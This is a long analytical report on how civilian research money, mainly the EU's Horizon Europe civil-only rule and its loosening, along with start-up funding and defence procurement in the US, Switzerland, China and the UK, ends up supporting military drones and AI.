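A funder cannot choose who reads an open paper, but researchers must apply to use a public supercomputer, so its owner can turn a military project away or ask what a model is for before training starts. This gives the funder some control while the work is under way, but none once the group has released the model. Restricting access also matters less to armies that can buy their own computers, and to developers such as Ukraine's drone makers, who need only small models that run on cheap chips.

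## The European Union's civil-only rule and its loosening

Research funders can set the terms of their own grants, though they cannot control what private companies release. Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027, was set up to fund only research with "an exclusive focus on civil applications". This rule can keep European research money away from armed forces only if a promise in a grant application still has an effect once the researchers have results and a company has a product to sell.

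Lawmakers chose the rule deliberately. In 2018 the European Commission proposed that Horizon Europe focus on civil applications, but not exclusively. The European Parliament and the member governments made the focus exclusive and left defence research to the European Defence Fund. The Commission called this an "explicit political choice" in its White Paper of January 2024. The EU treaties did not require the rule. Campaigners sometimes trace it to the treaties' ban on using the EU budget for "operations having military or defence implications", but the Defence Fund pays for defence research under the same treaties.

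### What applicants promise, and who checks

Officials apply the rule to applicants' intentions, although it sounds as if it sorts technologies into civil and military ones. The fullest account is the European Commission's *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*, written for Horizon 2020, the previous programme, which had the same rule. The deciding factor is the project's objective, so a project counts as civil if the applicants intend the technology for non-military activities.

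Under the note, neither a project's participants nor its subject determines whether it qualifies. Arms companies and military laboratories can take part. Research on explosives or chemical weapons can qualify if it aims only at civilian applications, and EU programmes have funded such projects. Dual-use technology qualifies if the research is "fully motivated by, and limited to" civil applications.

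The 2021 guidance for Horizon Europe keeps this approach, and adds the Italian defence ministry to the examples of past participants. The flood group would meet the rule at four points:

1. In its application, the group confirms its civil focus and promises to get any export licence it needs. Under Horizon 2020, applicants ticked a box in the ethics table and then explained the civil purpose in the section on objectives.
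2. The scientific reviewers check that focus. Under Horizon 2020, they and Commission staff could declare a proposal ineligible.
3. While the project runs, another check is optional. The European Commission guidance says that compliance "can be checked", not that anyone has to check it.
4. After the project ends, the guidance provides for no further checks.

The fourth point matters most for military use. In 2025 the French newspaper Le Monde investigated disputed Horizon projects with the Belgian paper De Tijd. Le Monde's article, republished as *EU-Israel scientific collaborations face criticism over potential military use* by AURDIP, a French association of academics that campaigns on Palestine, reports that the Commission had no mechanism to monitor medium- and long-term military uses. Project partners agree among themselves how to share intellectual property and whether to turn the results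 into products. Export controls apply with or without a grant, but they do not stop a company from selling to its own country's army.

The test also relies on what applicants write, so it mostly catches the candid ones. According to the White Paper, a proposal should get no money if it includes a defence application. A drone company therefore fails if it names an army among its future customers, but passes with the same drone if it names only fire brigades. Until May 2024 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, used a definition of dual use that was harder to get round, because it required the borrower to expect most of its revenue from civilian applications. A borrower could exaggerate its forecast, but the bank could check it against the order book.

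The Commission never promised that armies would gain nothing from civil research. In 2013, shortly before Horizon 2020 began, it announced that it would evaluate how the programme's civil results could also benefit the defence industry. The rule was meant only to prevent deliberate contributions to military capability while a project was running.

### Xtend and Sightec

Xtend, an Israeli start-up, received €50,000 from the EU in the first half of 2020 to study the feasibility of its Skylord Xtender drone system. According to Le Monde, the stated aim was to open up uses in "public safety and security, construction, industrial inspection and entertainment". The money came from Horizon 2020, which had the same civil-only rule as Horizon Europe. Critics usually place the grant under Horizon Europe, as Statewatch's *EU-funded drone technology being used in war on Gaza* does, but that programme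 only began in 2021.

The following account comes mainly from an analysis by Statewatch (2024), a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, and Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a German anti-militarist research group. For the study, Xtend analysed the drone market, worked out how to improve its prototype and looked for partners to produce and sell it. In May 2021 the press reported that the company had a contract to supply drones of this type to the Pentagon, that the Israeli defence ministry was involved in the deal, and that Israeli special forces already used Xtend's systems. Four days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army chose Xtend as a core partner, and the company put its other work aside. Its drones have explored tunnels in Gaza and can carry small explosive charges, for example to break down doors.

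The study's final report had highlighted the drone's ability to navigate indoors without GPS, which few competing products could match. That ability is useful in a tunnel under Gaza, but also in a mine or a burning building. A reviewer in 2020 could not have separated the military use from the civil ones by looking at the technology, and the rule required only a civil aim.

The Xtend case is weak evidence that EU money strengthened the Israeli army. The prototype already existed, and the €50,000 grant would pay an engineer for less than a year. Statewatch itself doubts that the grant made a significant contribution. Xtend would very probably have supplied the army without the money.

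The Xtend case is much better evidence about the civil-only condition than about the company's intentions. The condition did not bind Xtend after the study ended, so even an official who read about the Pentagon contract in 2021 would have had no breach to act on. The case does not show that the company misled anyone, because start-ups often switch to whichever customer pays. According to Le Monde, Xtend had still not broken through in the construction or domestic drone markets by 2025, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a sincere civilian plan failed or the plan was a cover story.

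Sightec, another Israeli company, is a harder case for the rule's defenders. It received almost €2.5 million, about fifty times as much as Xtend, for AUTOFLY, a project that ran from April 2022 to December 2023. The declared purpose was to deliver parcels by drone, with lower greenhouse gas emissions than delivery by road. The technical aim was to use AI to let drones fly without GPS or radio contact, even when someone is jamming the signals.

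Statewatch argues that online shops do not have much trouble with jamming and that the project served a military need. The argument is not conclusive, since a drone flying over houses has to cope with losing its signal, and Statewatch accepts that jamming equipment has become easier to obtain. But there were already press reports in 2021, which Statewatch calls isolated and weakly documented, that Israeli police had used Sightec's systems and that the systems had played a part in fighting in Gaza. By 2024 the company's website was aimed mainly at military and security customers. When a proposal is about delivering parcels, a purpose test gives reviewers little reason to look at the company's other customers or how they use its systems.

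### A rescue project with a defence ministry in it

Both of these grants went to single companies. ResponDrone, which Statewatch also examined, was a consortium project on a subject similar to the flood project's. Over three years from May 2019, its members built a system of several drones to help emergency services assess damage, search for people and fight forest fires. The EU paid almost €8 million of the €8.26 million cost.

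The German Aerospace Centre coordinated the project and received €1.3 million. Alpha Unmanned Systems, a Spanish maker of small unmanned helicopters, got just over €1.4 million. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a large arms manufacturer, got about the same, and the Israeli defence ministry got €100,000. Together, IAI and the ministry received nearly a fifth of the EU's contribution. Thales, a French defence company, also took part.

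The project's reports fit its civilian label. In Israel, the partners seem to have concentrated on emergencies such as earthquakes, where the army is one of the first responders. But the consortium also tested sensors that find and follow people, in some cases autonomously, which an army could use to find soldiers.

Early in the ResponDrone project, IAI and Alpha announced a joint product called Multiflyer, a squadron of small unmanned helicopters for "non-military and homeland security tasks". Statewatch points out that in Israel such tasks can involve the army. Because the announcement came so early, Multiflyer probably did not depend much on ResponDrone's results, and Alpha had exported its technology to Israel before the project started. Statewatch documents no use of the project's results in war.

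ResponDrone raises a different problem from Xtend. The civil-only rule let the EU pay the defence ministry to take part and work alongside the researchers, which is how armies pick up tacit knowledge. A partner test would have excluded the ministry and IAI, but it would also have excluded armed forces that fly rescue missions and know what rescuers need.

UnderSec, a project on the security of ships and ports under the current programme, has a similar mix of partners. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, coordinates it. The EU awarded the project almost €6 million from October 2023, including almost €450,000 for the Israeli arms company Rafael and €100,000 for the Israeli defence ministry. According to Le Monde, the ministry appointed its former head of counterterrorism and special forces to the board that oversees the project's security assessment.

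These cases are a small share of the 921 Horizon projects with Israeli participants that Le Monde and De Tijd counted. The participants expected to receive more than €1.1 billion, a little over 1% of the programme's budget. Most of the projects concern subjects such as medicine, biology and history.

### The Commission's defence

In November 2024 Zaharieva, the research commissioner, said that no research project with defence significance had received European money. This is true only if a project's declared aim determines whether it has defence significance. Ten months earlier, the Commission wrote in a White Paper that the European Innovation Council (EIC), Horizon's scheme for start-ups and risky inventions, had supported companies with dual-use potential in drones, unmanned vehicles, cybersecurity and AI, all "with an exclusive focus on civil applications".

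When asked in 2025 about the disputed projects, the Commission said it had checked or was checking them, and had so far found no breach of ethical rules by Israeli participants. Critics mostly object to what the rules allow, which this response does not address.

The Left, a group in the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to refuse to fund any dual-use research. Ehler, Parliament's lead negotiator on Horizon, replied that excluding every technology with a possible military use, and every organisation with ties to an army, would significantly limit civilian research in Europe. For AI, he is clearly right about the technologies, since little research in the field would remain eligible. The effect of excluding the organisations is less clear. ResponDrone could probably have replaced IAI with a civilian company, and nobody has estimated how many projects depend on a defence partner.

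In July 2025, after a review of Israel's human rights obligations, the Commission proposed suspending Israeli companies from the EIC Accelerator, which gives start-ups grants and investment. It explained that the scheme supports technologies with "potential dual-use applications". Marc Botenga, a Belgian member of The Left, called this a contradiction, because Horizon was supposed to be purely civilian. Under the guidance it was not a contradiction, because the Accelerator could fund a drone with military potential as long as the company applied with a civil aim.

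Botenga had a better point about what the rule achieved. If a civil aim had been enough to keep the technology out of military hands, the Commission would have had no reason to mention dual use when it proposed the suspension. The proposal was a partner test, since it would have excluded companies by country, whatever they intended to do. It covered only the Accelerator, so it would not have affected consortia such as UnderSec. It needed a qualified majority of member governments and did not get one that summer.

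The same month, the Commission also proposed opening the whole of the next Horizon programme to dual use. Military potential had become a reason to fund European start-ups but also to suspend Israeli ones, which is consistent only if the deciding factor is which army benefits.

Universities could still decide for themselves whether to stay in a project. MultiSpin.AI, a Horizon project on decentralised AI systems led by Bar-Ilan University in Israel, had a partner that works with the country's security services. The Brussels university VUB withdrew after its ethics committee reviewed the project. The Université Catholique de Louvain stayed, citing academic freedom.

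### How the rule came undone

The White Paper opened a public consultation on how to support dual-use research. One option was to do more within the existing rules, and another was to drop the civil-only condition in selected parts of the next programme. Under the existing rules, an EIC scheme that helps researchers commercialise their results had already accepted proposals based on defence research since 2023, provided that the new project was purely civil.

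The Commission then moved faster than either option suggested. In March 2025 it announced that the EIC would be able to invest in dual-use technologies, as Science|Business reported, which meant changing the current programme before the next one. The amending law, as agreed that November, justifies the change mainly on the grounds that investors regard defence companies as risky, so public money has to help bring in private money (European Parliament, 2025).

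In July the Commission extended the plan from the EIC to its whole proposed 2028–2034 programme (Greenacre, 2025, *Horizon Europe will be 'dual use by default,' Zaharieva says*). The proposal also allowed the EIC's start-up scheme to fund projects focused on defence applications, according to Agence Europe's *Infrastructure, civil and military use, EU Startup and Scaleup strategy*. Research ministers accepted the principle on 30 September, but wanted dual-use projects only "in a limited and reasoned way" (Agence Europe, *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*).

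On 16 December 2025 Parliament approved the amendment to the current programme by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions. The Left had tabled a motion to reject it. As summarised in the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025), the amendment makes two separate changes:

- As an exception, Horizon Europe can support civilian applications with military potential, mainly through the Accelerator. Start-ups and small companies in the EU and in associated countries can apply.
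- The EIC can also support companies that work on critical defence technologies. Only companies from the EU, Ukraine and the countries of the European Economic Area (EEA) that take part in Horizon can apply, and not if owners from elsewhere control them.

Israel is associated with Horizon Europe but is not in the EEA. On the face of the text, an Israeli start-up cannot get the defence money but can apply to the Accelerator, and it no longer has to avoid mentioning its product's military potential. The amendment therefore does nothing to prevent another case like Xtend's.

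In June 2026, the EIC opened its funding to start-ups with dual-use technologies, including AI and robotics. They can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU research and innovation funding expands to defence and dual-use technologies* (2026). A separate €100 million call for growing defence companies covers fields such as missile defence and drones, and is the first time an EU programme has bought shares in defence companies directly. At the maximum of €30 million each, the call would cover only three companies, although the EIC expects other investors to put in at least three to five times as much. Zaharieva defended the change, saying the EIC "was built to take risks" (The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*).

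### What the next programme would allow

The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), dated 24 June, sets out the member governments' position on the 2028–2034 programme. Horizon would "follow a dual-use by design approach" through calls reserved for dual-use technologies. In open calls, dual-use activities "may also be supported". The flood group could still propose a purely civilian project, but it might compete with a group that wants to find armoured vehicles as well as flooded houses.

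Only the EIC could fund research that focuses on defence, through separate calls and up to a maximum share of the innovation budget. The governments have agreed that there should be a limit but not on the figure, which the text leaves as "[X%]". Under the Commission's proposed innovation budget of €38.8 billion, each percentage point would be worth about €388 million over seven years, nearly four times the 2026 defence call. The limit does not apply to dual-use projects, which would probably receive most of the money that could help armed forces. Ministers want to keep dual use "limited" but have set no ceiling on it.

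The text's list of activities that Horizon may not fund includes cloning humans for reproduction and creating embryos purely for research, but not military research. The remaining safeguards mostly concern foreign armies. The Council defines research security partly as managing the risk that knowledge reaches "military or intelligence purposes in third countries" (countries outside the EU). Calls may exclude organisations based on their location or ownership, and the Commission can end a project that breaks the security rules. This is much closer to the American approach than to the old civil-only rule.

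| | Horizon Europe from 2021 | After the December 2025 amendment | Council position for 2028–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use technology | Allowed if the stated aim is civil | Start-ups may also have military uses in view | Has its own calls; allowed in open calls |
| Defence-focused work | Not allowed | Allowed for some companies in the EIC | Separate EIC calls, up to a share not yet agreed |
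| Exclusion because of partners | Military ties do not exclude anyone | Defence calls exclude most non-European companies | Defence calls do the same; other calls may exclude partners on security grounds |
| Later sale to an EU army | Not restricted | Not restricted | Not restricted |

Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. Its main public demands were a budget of €200 billion, guaranteed money for the EIC and the European Research Council, which funds basic research, and a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities (The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026)). Dual use was not among these demands, but it is still likely to be difficult in the negotiations, as Ehler predicted in 2025, when he told Science|Business he was "relatively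 sceptical" about merging civil and military research.

The committee's position was due to go to a plenary session next. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November does not list Horizon among that session's main votes. Negotiations with the governments also cannot start until the governments agree on their own mandate, including the overall level of funding. The civil-only rule, with its exceptions for the EIC, stays in force until the new programme starts in 2028.

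### What the condition controlled

The rule did limit what Horizon money paid for. Defence companies could not use the money to develop military applications, and defence ministries could not apply for Horizon's procurement grants to buy them. The condition had an effect, since the Commission needed a change in the law to let start-ups plan for military customers. The rule worked best when a company was adapting a general method to an army's needs, because civil and military work are easiest to tell apart at that stage.

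The civil-only rule gave the Commission no control over who learned from the work, who bought the product or what the company did next. Xtend and the ResponDrone partners could benefit an army in these ways, and a stricter reading of the proposals would not have prevented it. The Commission would have needed to exclude military partners or restrict the use of results for years after the last payment, and the rule did neither.

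The loosening will therefore change little about what armies can take from published European research. It will probably matter more for start-ups, which can now openly use civilian research money to prepare a product for a defence ministry. The Commission will at least know more about which armies the companies it funds hope to supply. Researchers who joined Horizon projects because the programme was civilian lose the old rule's assurance that the work they were paid to do was civilian.

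## How start-ups and defence procurement draw on civilian research

How much the EU's new rules for start-ups will help armies depends on whether companies are drawn into military work by the research grant or by a later defence contract. If it is the grant, funders can slow the flow of civilian research into military use by choosing projects more carefully. If companies would keep serving civilians until a defence ministry made them an offer, the ministry determines whether the research reaches the military, often years after the grant has ended.

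### When civilian customers are slow

Suppose the flood group's company raises €1.5 million and spends €100,000 a month, so it has 15 months to find an income. The insurers want to try the flood maps for two winters before they pay, which takes 24 months. In month ten, a defence ministry offers €600,000 for a trial of vehicle tracking. That covers only six more months, but investors now put in more money because the ministry could become a large customer.

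By the time the insurers are ready, the company has hired people who know about armoured vehicles and promised the ministry a second version. It could still sell flood maps, but its best engineers are busy. This can happen without anyone misleading the research council.

Defence ministries now run programmes that make such offers early. In the United States, the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) reserves part of federal research money for small companies. The Pentagon accounted for $1.32 billion of the $3.11 billion that agencies spent through it in 2018, according to *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024). A company gets a small award to test an idea and can then apply for a larger one to build a prototype. The armed forces must sign a separate contract to use the result.

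For decades the Air Force told SBIR applicants exactly what it wanted, such as a coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added "open topics", in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Companies can use these topics to bring in work that research councils and others have already funded, instead of doing new research commissioned for defence. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to hold open-topic competitions.

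Other programmes work similarly. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, founded in 2015, looks for commercial products that could solve a military problem and pays for prototypes under looser rules than ordinary procurement. NATO's accelerator, DIANA, has offered companies €100,000 each, with up to €300,000 more for those it keeps on, and takes no shares in return. The EU's AGILE programme aims to get technologies such as AI and robotics into member states' armed forces faster. Before the July deal on the programme, two parliamentary committees asked for simpler rules for start-ups and wanted Ukraine to be able to buy any resulting product, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026).

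All of these programmes pay for adaptation and testing, the steps that a published paper leaves undone.

### What a $50,000 award changes

The open topics gave economists an unusually good chance to measure how having a defence customer affects a company. Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 companies that applied to the Air Force between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the available budget set the cutoff for winning. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so if the winners do better afterwards, the award is probably the reason.

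Winning an open award, typically $50,000 for three months' work, raised a company's chance of later getting a Pentagon contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points. About one in six companies in the whole sample got such a contract. The award also raised the chance of venture capital investment by about 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards were three times as large but had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, and seemed only to help companies win more SBIR awards.

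The open award may work partly as a signal, because a start-up can show investors that a large defence customer is interested in something it was already developing for private buyers. The effect was relatively larger for companies outside the defence sector.

The award is also cheap. If each $50,000 award raises a firm's chance of becoming an Air Force supplier by 11.4 percentage points, the Air Force gains one extra supplier for about $440,000 in awards ($50,000 ÷ 0.114), before it pays for any products. That is less than a fifth of what the EU gave Sightec to develop parcel drones.

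These numbers need some caution:

- The margin of error is wide. The authors are confident that open awards do better than conventional ones, but much less sure by how much.
- They linked contracts to companies, not to technologies. One of their examples, Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won its award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months is very little time for a three-month study to lead to a launch contract, so the Air Force may well have had its eye on Aevum already.
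- Every company in the study had chosen to apply to the Air Force. The results don't show what an offer would do to a company that had no interest in military work.
- One author works for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid Pentagon employee for the research. The method leaves them little room to tilt the result, though.

Anduril is the authors' most striking success, but it is a poor example of civilian technology moving into military use because it has built military products since its founding in 2017. It won an open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023.

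A small push from a defence customer makes a real difference to companies that are already willing. Civilian grants can matter too. In an earlier study, Howell found strong positive effects from the Energy Department's SBIR awards, which are civilian. Probably, civilian funding affects which companies exist, and defence customers then influence which of them supply an army.

### From a student project to strike drones

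The history of the drone software company Auterion, which goes back nearly two decades, shows how both start-ups and defence procurement draw on civilian research. In 2008 Lorenz Meier, a student at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal technology institute, wanted to make drones fly themselves using cameras. He recruited 14 fellow students to build the hardware and software, which they called Pixhawk, according to Auterion's history of the project.

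Civilian bodies paid for at least part of the research. In Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues (2012), in *PIXHAWK*, the researchers thank the Swiss National Science Foundation and an EU project called sFly. The EU's research database, CORDIS, describes sFly's goal as very small helicopters that could find their way through cities without GPS and fly in small swarms. The uses it lists include search and rescue, environmental monitoring, security surveillance and law enforcement, but nothing military. (One of Meier's co-authors held a scholarship from DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, so the group was not cut off from defence money.)

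The link from these grants to the later weapons is weaker than it looks. Meier is best known for PX4, an autopilot that the Dronecode Foundation dates to 2011 and that is separate from the Pixhawk research drone. On an old university web page, *Lorenz Meier*, Meier mentions taking part in sFly in 2011 and 2012 but working on PX4 in "spare time". Meier also had fellowships from Qualcomm in 2012 and Amazon in 2014, according to a conference biography on Sched. Civilian grants therefore paid for the laboratory work in which Meier learned the subject, but there is no evidence that they paid for PX4 itself.

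PX4's developers also released it for free under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, so any army could have put it into a drone without talking to ETH.

Meier co-founded Auterion in 2017 and at first focused on civilian business. Science|Business' *ETH Zurich spin-out Auterion raises $10M to disrupt the drone industry* reports that an early $10 million investment backed an operating system for commercial drone companies. The first uses were delivery and mapping, and the company had a policy against weapons. But the civilian market was slow. Romeo Durscher, a former manager, told Swissinfo's *Switzerland's drone dilemma* that Auterion struggled to sell to fire brigades and similar services, and that investors wanted a market worth many millions.

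In June 2024, during Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, Auterion announced a small computer that steers attack drones to their targets despite jamming, and said the device had already worked in combat. The company had recently moved its headquarters from Zurich to Arlington, Virginia, close to the Pentagon. Its code of ethics now allows weapons but limits customers to democracies with a free press.

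The orders grew quickly:

- In July 2025 the company said it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, Reuters reported. That is about $1,500 a kit. Meier called it ten times the previous volume, according to Katsimon (2025), in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*.
- That September it raised $130 million. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital backed $25 million of it, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion secures $130 million to scale AI defence software*. "We see ourselves as a war tech company," Meier told a conference that month, as quoted in Resilience Media's *Auterion Raises €130M, Unveils Long-Range Strike Drone, and Pushes into Ukraine* (2025).
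- By September 2026 Auterion and a Ukrainian partner were building more than 5,000 long-range strike drones in Germany, with about €300 million from the German government, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). One model can fly up to 1,500 km.

About twelve years passed between sFly and the computer for attack drones. PX4 was available to every armed force in the world during that time, but Ukraine received tens of thousands of units only after a war created demand and the Pentagon paid. This suggests that finding a paying customer was the decisive step. The grants still mattered, because sFly trained people in flight without GPS, a skill that jamming later made valuable. But other groups were working on the same problem, and at least one Ukrainian company built guided drones on a rival free autopilot. Without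 the Swiss and EU grants, Ukraine would probably have had such drones anyway, perhaps somewhat later.

Swiss neutrality law forbids arms exports to states at war, a barrier that most countries lack. Auterion says its Zurich staff work only on civilian business. A board member of the Swiss drone industry association has complained that German and French competitors get orders from Ukraine that Swiss makers cannot accept because of neutrality. The law seems to keep military work out of Zurich, but it did not stop Auterion, which developed there, from doing that work elsewhere.

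Other Swiss technology has reached armies by shorter routes. SenseFly, a spin-off of the federal institute in Lausanne, first made drones for farmers. US forces used its mapping drone in the war in Afghanistan, and the company now belongs to an American firm. Chips from u-blox, another ETH spin-off, turned up in Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. A Swiss funder or company would be unlikely to choose Russia as a customer, but anyone can buy such chips from a distributor, so they can reach Russia without a defence contract.

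### A robot dog with defence money behind it

People often describe Ghost Robotics as university research that became a weapon. Avik De and Gavin Kenneally were doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania when they founded the company in 2015 to build four-legged robots. The US Air Force uses the robots to patrol bases. In 2021 a gun maker showed one with a rifle on its back at an Army trade fair, and in 2024 the South Korean arms company LIG Nex1 bought a majority stake in the business.

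However, the military had partly funded the original research. The students' laboratory had worked on walking robots for years with money from DARPA and later from an Army research programme. Ghost Robotics is therefore weak evidence on whether civilian grants feed military capability. Like YOLO, its technology had Pentagon funding from the beginning, and a civil-only rule at the National Science Foundation would have left most of this route to military use open.

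### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

China's government has pushed civilian companies and universities towards military work for more than a decade, so its purchases show how far a state can speed up the flow of civilian research into military use. In their CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found that the contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and looked closely at the 338 that won at least two.

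| Kind of supplier | Number | Contracts with a published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| "Nontraditional vendors" | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

A nontraditional vendor is a company that does not report state ownership on its own website. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. They make up 72% of the repeat suppliers. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about 26% of the published value. The average state-owned supplier earned about $6 million over the two years, compared with about $0.4 million for the average nontraditional vendor.

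Civilian companies can therefore enter defence procurement, but most large orders still go to the old defence industry. State-owned giants and long-standing defence institutes took eleven of the top fifteen places. According to the paper, newcomers still face high barriers, especially for major weapons, which the military has traditionally bought from state-owned companies without competition. One of the first known exceptions is the TB-001, a combat drone from Sichuan Tengden that the Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden's founder, however, had been a senior designer at a state aircraft institute.

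The study covers only public notices, whose total value of $535.5 million is tiny beside a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified purchases may look quite different. Many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have state ties that their websites don't mention. The study also does not establish whether government policy caused the newcomers' success or Chinese technology companies would have grown into this market anyway. It does not trace who paid for the research behind the products, so its figures do not show what share came from civilian grants.

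The study shows that a military buyer's own habits can be a bigger obstacle than anything a research funder does. Small contracts, closed competitions and a preference for familiar suppliers hold companies back even when the head of state wants them involved. Western programmes such as the open topics aim to remove similar obstacles, so they may well do more to move civilian research into military use than any loosening of grant conditions.

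Universities in China also sell directly rather than through start-ups. East China Normal University, which an Australian database of defence ties rated "low risk", won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles map their surroundings. The authors stress that such contracts were not for basic research. A foreign funder using the database to choose partners would have seen no warning.

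### What a funder could ask of a start-up

If selling to a defence customer is the decisive step in turning civilian research into military capability, a funder who wants to prevent it has to keep some control over the company after the grant. It could take shares and insist on a veto over military sales, or require the company to get the funder's consent before selling to an army or being sold to a new owner. It could also demand its money back if the company turns to defence.

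Repayment is the simplest of these, and the arithmetic shows why it would rarely stop anyone. Let G be the grant, r the multiple of it that the company must repay, C the value of the defence contract and m the profit margin. The company still gains from the contract if

C × m > r × G.

A company that received a €500,000 grant and won a €50 million contract at a 10% margin would make €5 million in profit, so the funder would have to demand more than ten times the grant to make the contract unattractive. For the €50,000 that Xtend received, the funder would have to demand more than a hundred times as much. Ordinary repayment would still return money to civilian research, which some funders might think worthwhile in itself.

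Israel comes closest to using these tools. A company that takes a grant from the Israel Innovation Authority generally needs the authority's consent to transfer the resulting know-how abroad, and may have to pay up to six times the grant. This shows that a public funder can hold start-ups to such terms without driving all of them away. But the rule is meant to keep technology in the country, and it does not keep it from the Israeli army. The European Investment Bank used to require that borrowers expect mostly civilian revenue, which did address military use, but this was a condition on loans and the bank has dropped it.

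No civilian research funder seems to have used shares, consent or repayment to stop a start-up from supplying its own country's armed forces. The Swiss response to Auterion is probably typical. ETH's vice-president Vanessa Wood told Swissinfo that the university has no influence over the company's business decisions. Innosuisse, the national innovation agency, said that companies are responsible and must obey the law. The economics ministry said it was up to ETH to decide whether its spin-offs must follow any rules beyond export controls and sanctions.

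ETH had one good opportunity to impose a consent clause. In 2016, the year before Auterion's founding, it gave Meier a Pioneer Fellowship, which supports researchers who want to turn their work into a product. A clause in the fellowship would have bound the person about to start the company, whereas a condition on the sFly grant would have bound only the universities in the project. But the company had trouble raising money for fire-brigade drones, and a legal bar on its most promising customers would have made fundraising harder. Meier could also have turned the fellowship down and built on PX4 anyway.

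A veto also works only if the government is willing to let the funder use it. Switzerland might be willing because of its neutrality. Germany is paying for thousands of strike drones that run Auterion's software, so it has little reason to let its research agencies block the next such company.

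## National AI institutes, university ties and the people who move

A government that wants more military AI can ask the national research institutes it funds to work on it. The Alan Turing Institute in London is a good test case, because a minister asked it in writing to do this and it agreed within weeks.

### A letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The institute opened in 2015. It is a charity with its own trustees, but much of its money comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that runs Britain's civilian research councils. Defence and security were among its subjects from the start, alongside health and environmental sustainability, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). By 2025 it had a Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a centre for AI in cyber defence and another for emerging technology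 and security. The government therefore did not need to create a defence programme. It wanted the existing one to grow and the rest of the institute to fit around it, so the common description of a civilian institute converted into a defence one is only half right.

In 2024 the government promised the Alan Turing Institute £100 million. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair, Douglas Gurr, that its non-defence work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus" on defence and security, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle also wanted the institute to strengthen Britain's "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that the country controls itself, and said its long-term funding could be reviewed in 2026. Staff alleged that he had threatened to withdraw the money.

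The trustees could in principle have refused, but on 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied that protecting the country was "our duty" and agreed to step up defence work. They promised to continue environment and health research where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and charitable funders.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. Kyle moved to another job in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, but the policy remained. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that managers suggested at a staff meeting after the resignation that health and environment work could continue on money from outside government, then added that the institute had to concentrate on the government's priorities. A ministry spokesperson told the magazine that the institute was independent but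 "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for the government to have some input.

In October the institute announced a new programme, having closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit it. The figure does not separate projects that managers ended early from those that had finished anyway or moved elsewhere. According to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025), the institute kept its health and environment missions and added one to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. The board also hired Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise it on defence.

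In April 2026 a panel appointed by UKRI went further than the minister, recommending a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core" for the institute. The panel praised the institute's science but judged its strategy and value for money "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the new chief executive had until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then examine. UKRI is a civilian funder by any ordinary definition, so its money for this work still reaches the institute as civilian research funding.

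The institute kept to its new course even though, by July 2026, a new government had decided to close the ministry behind the original letter, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026).

### What became of the plan, and of health and environment

The September plan does not seem to be public, but its outline shows in what the institute's leaders have since told the press and put in job advertisements. George Williamson, the new chief executive, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that the institute would focus mainly on "national resilience", from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The Alan Turing Institute's September advertisement for a *Chief Technology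 Officer* gives its mission as "to secure the UK's national resilience for the age of AI". On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, where the April panel had marked the institute down. Their review may be the independent assessment that UKRI had promised.

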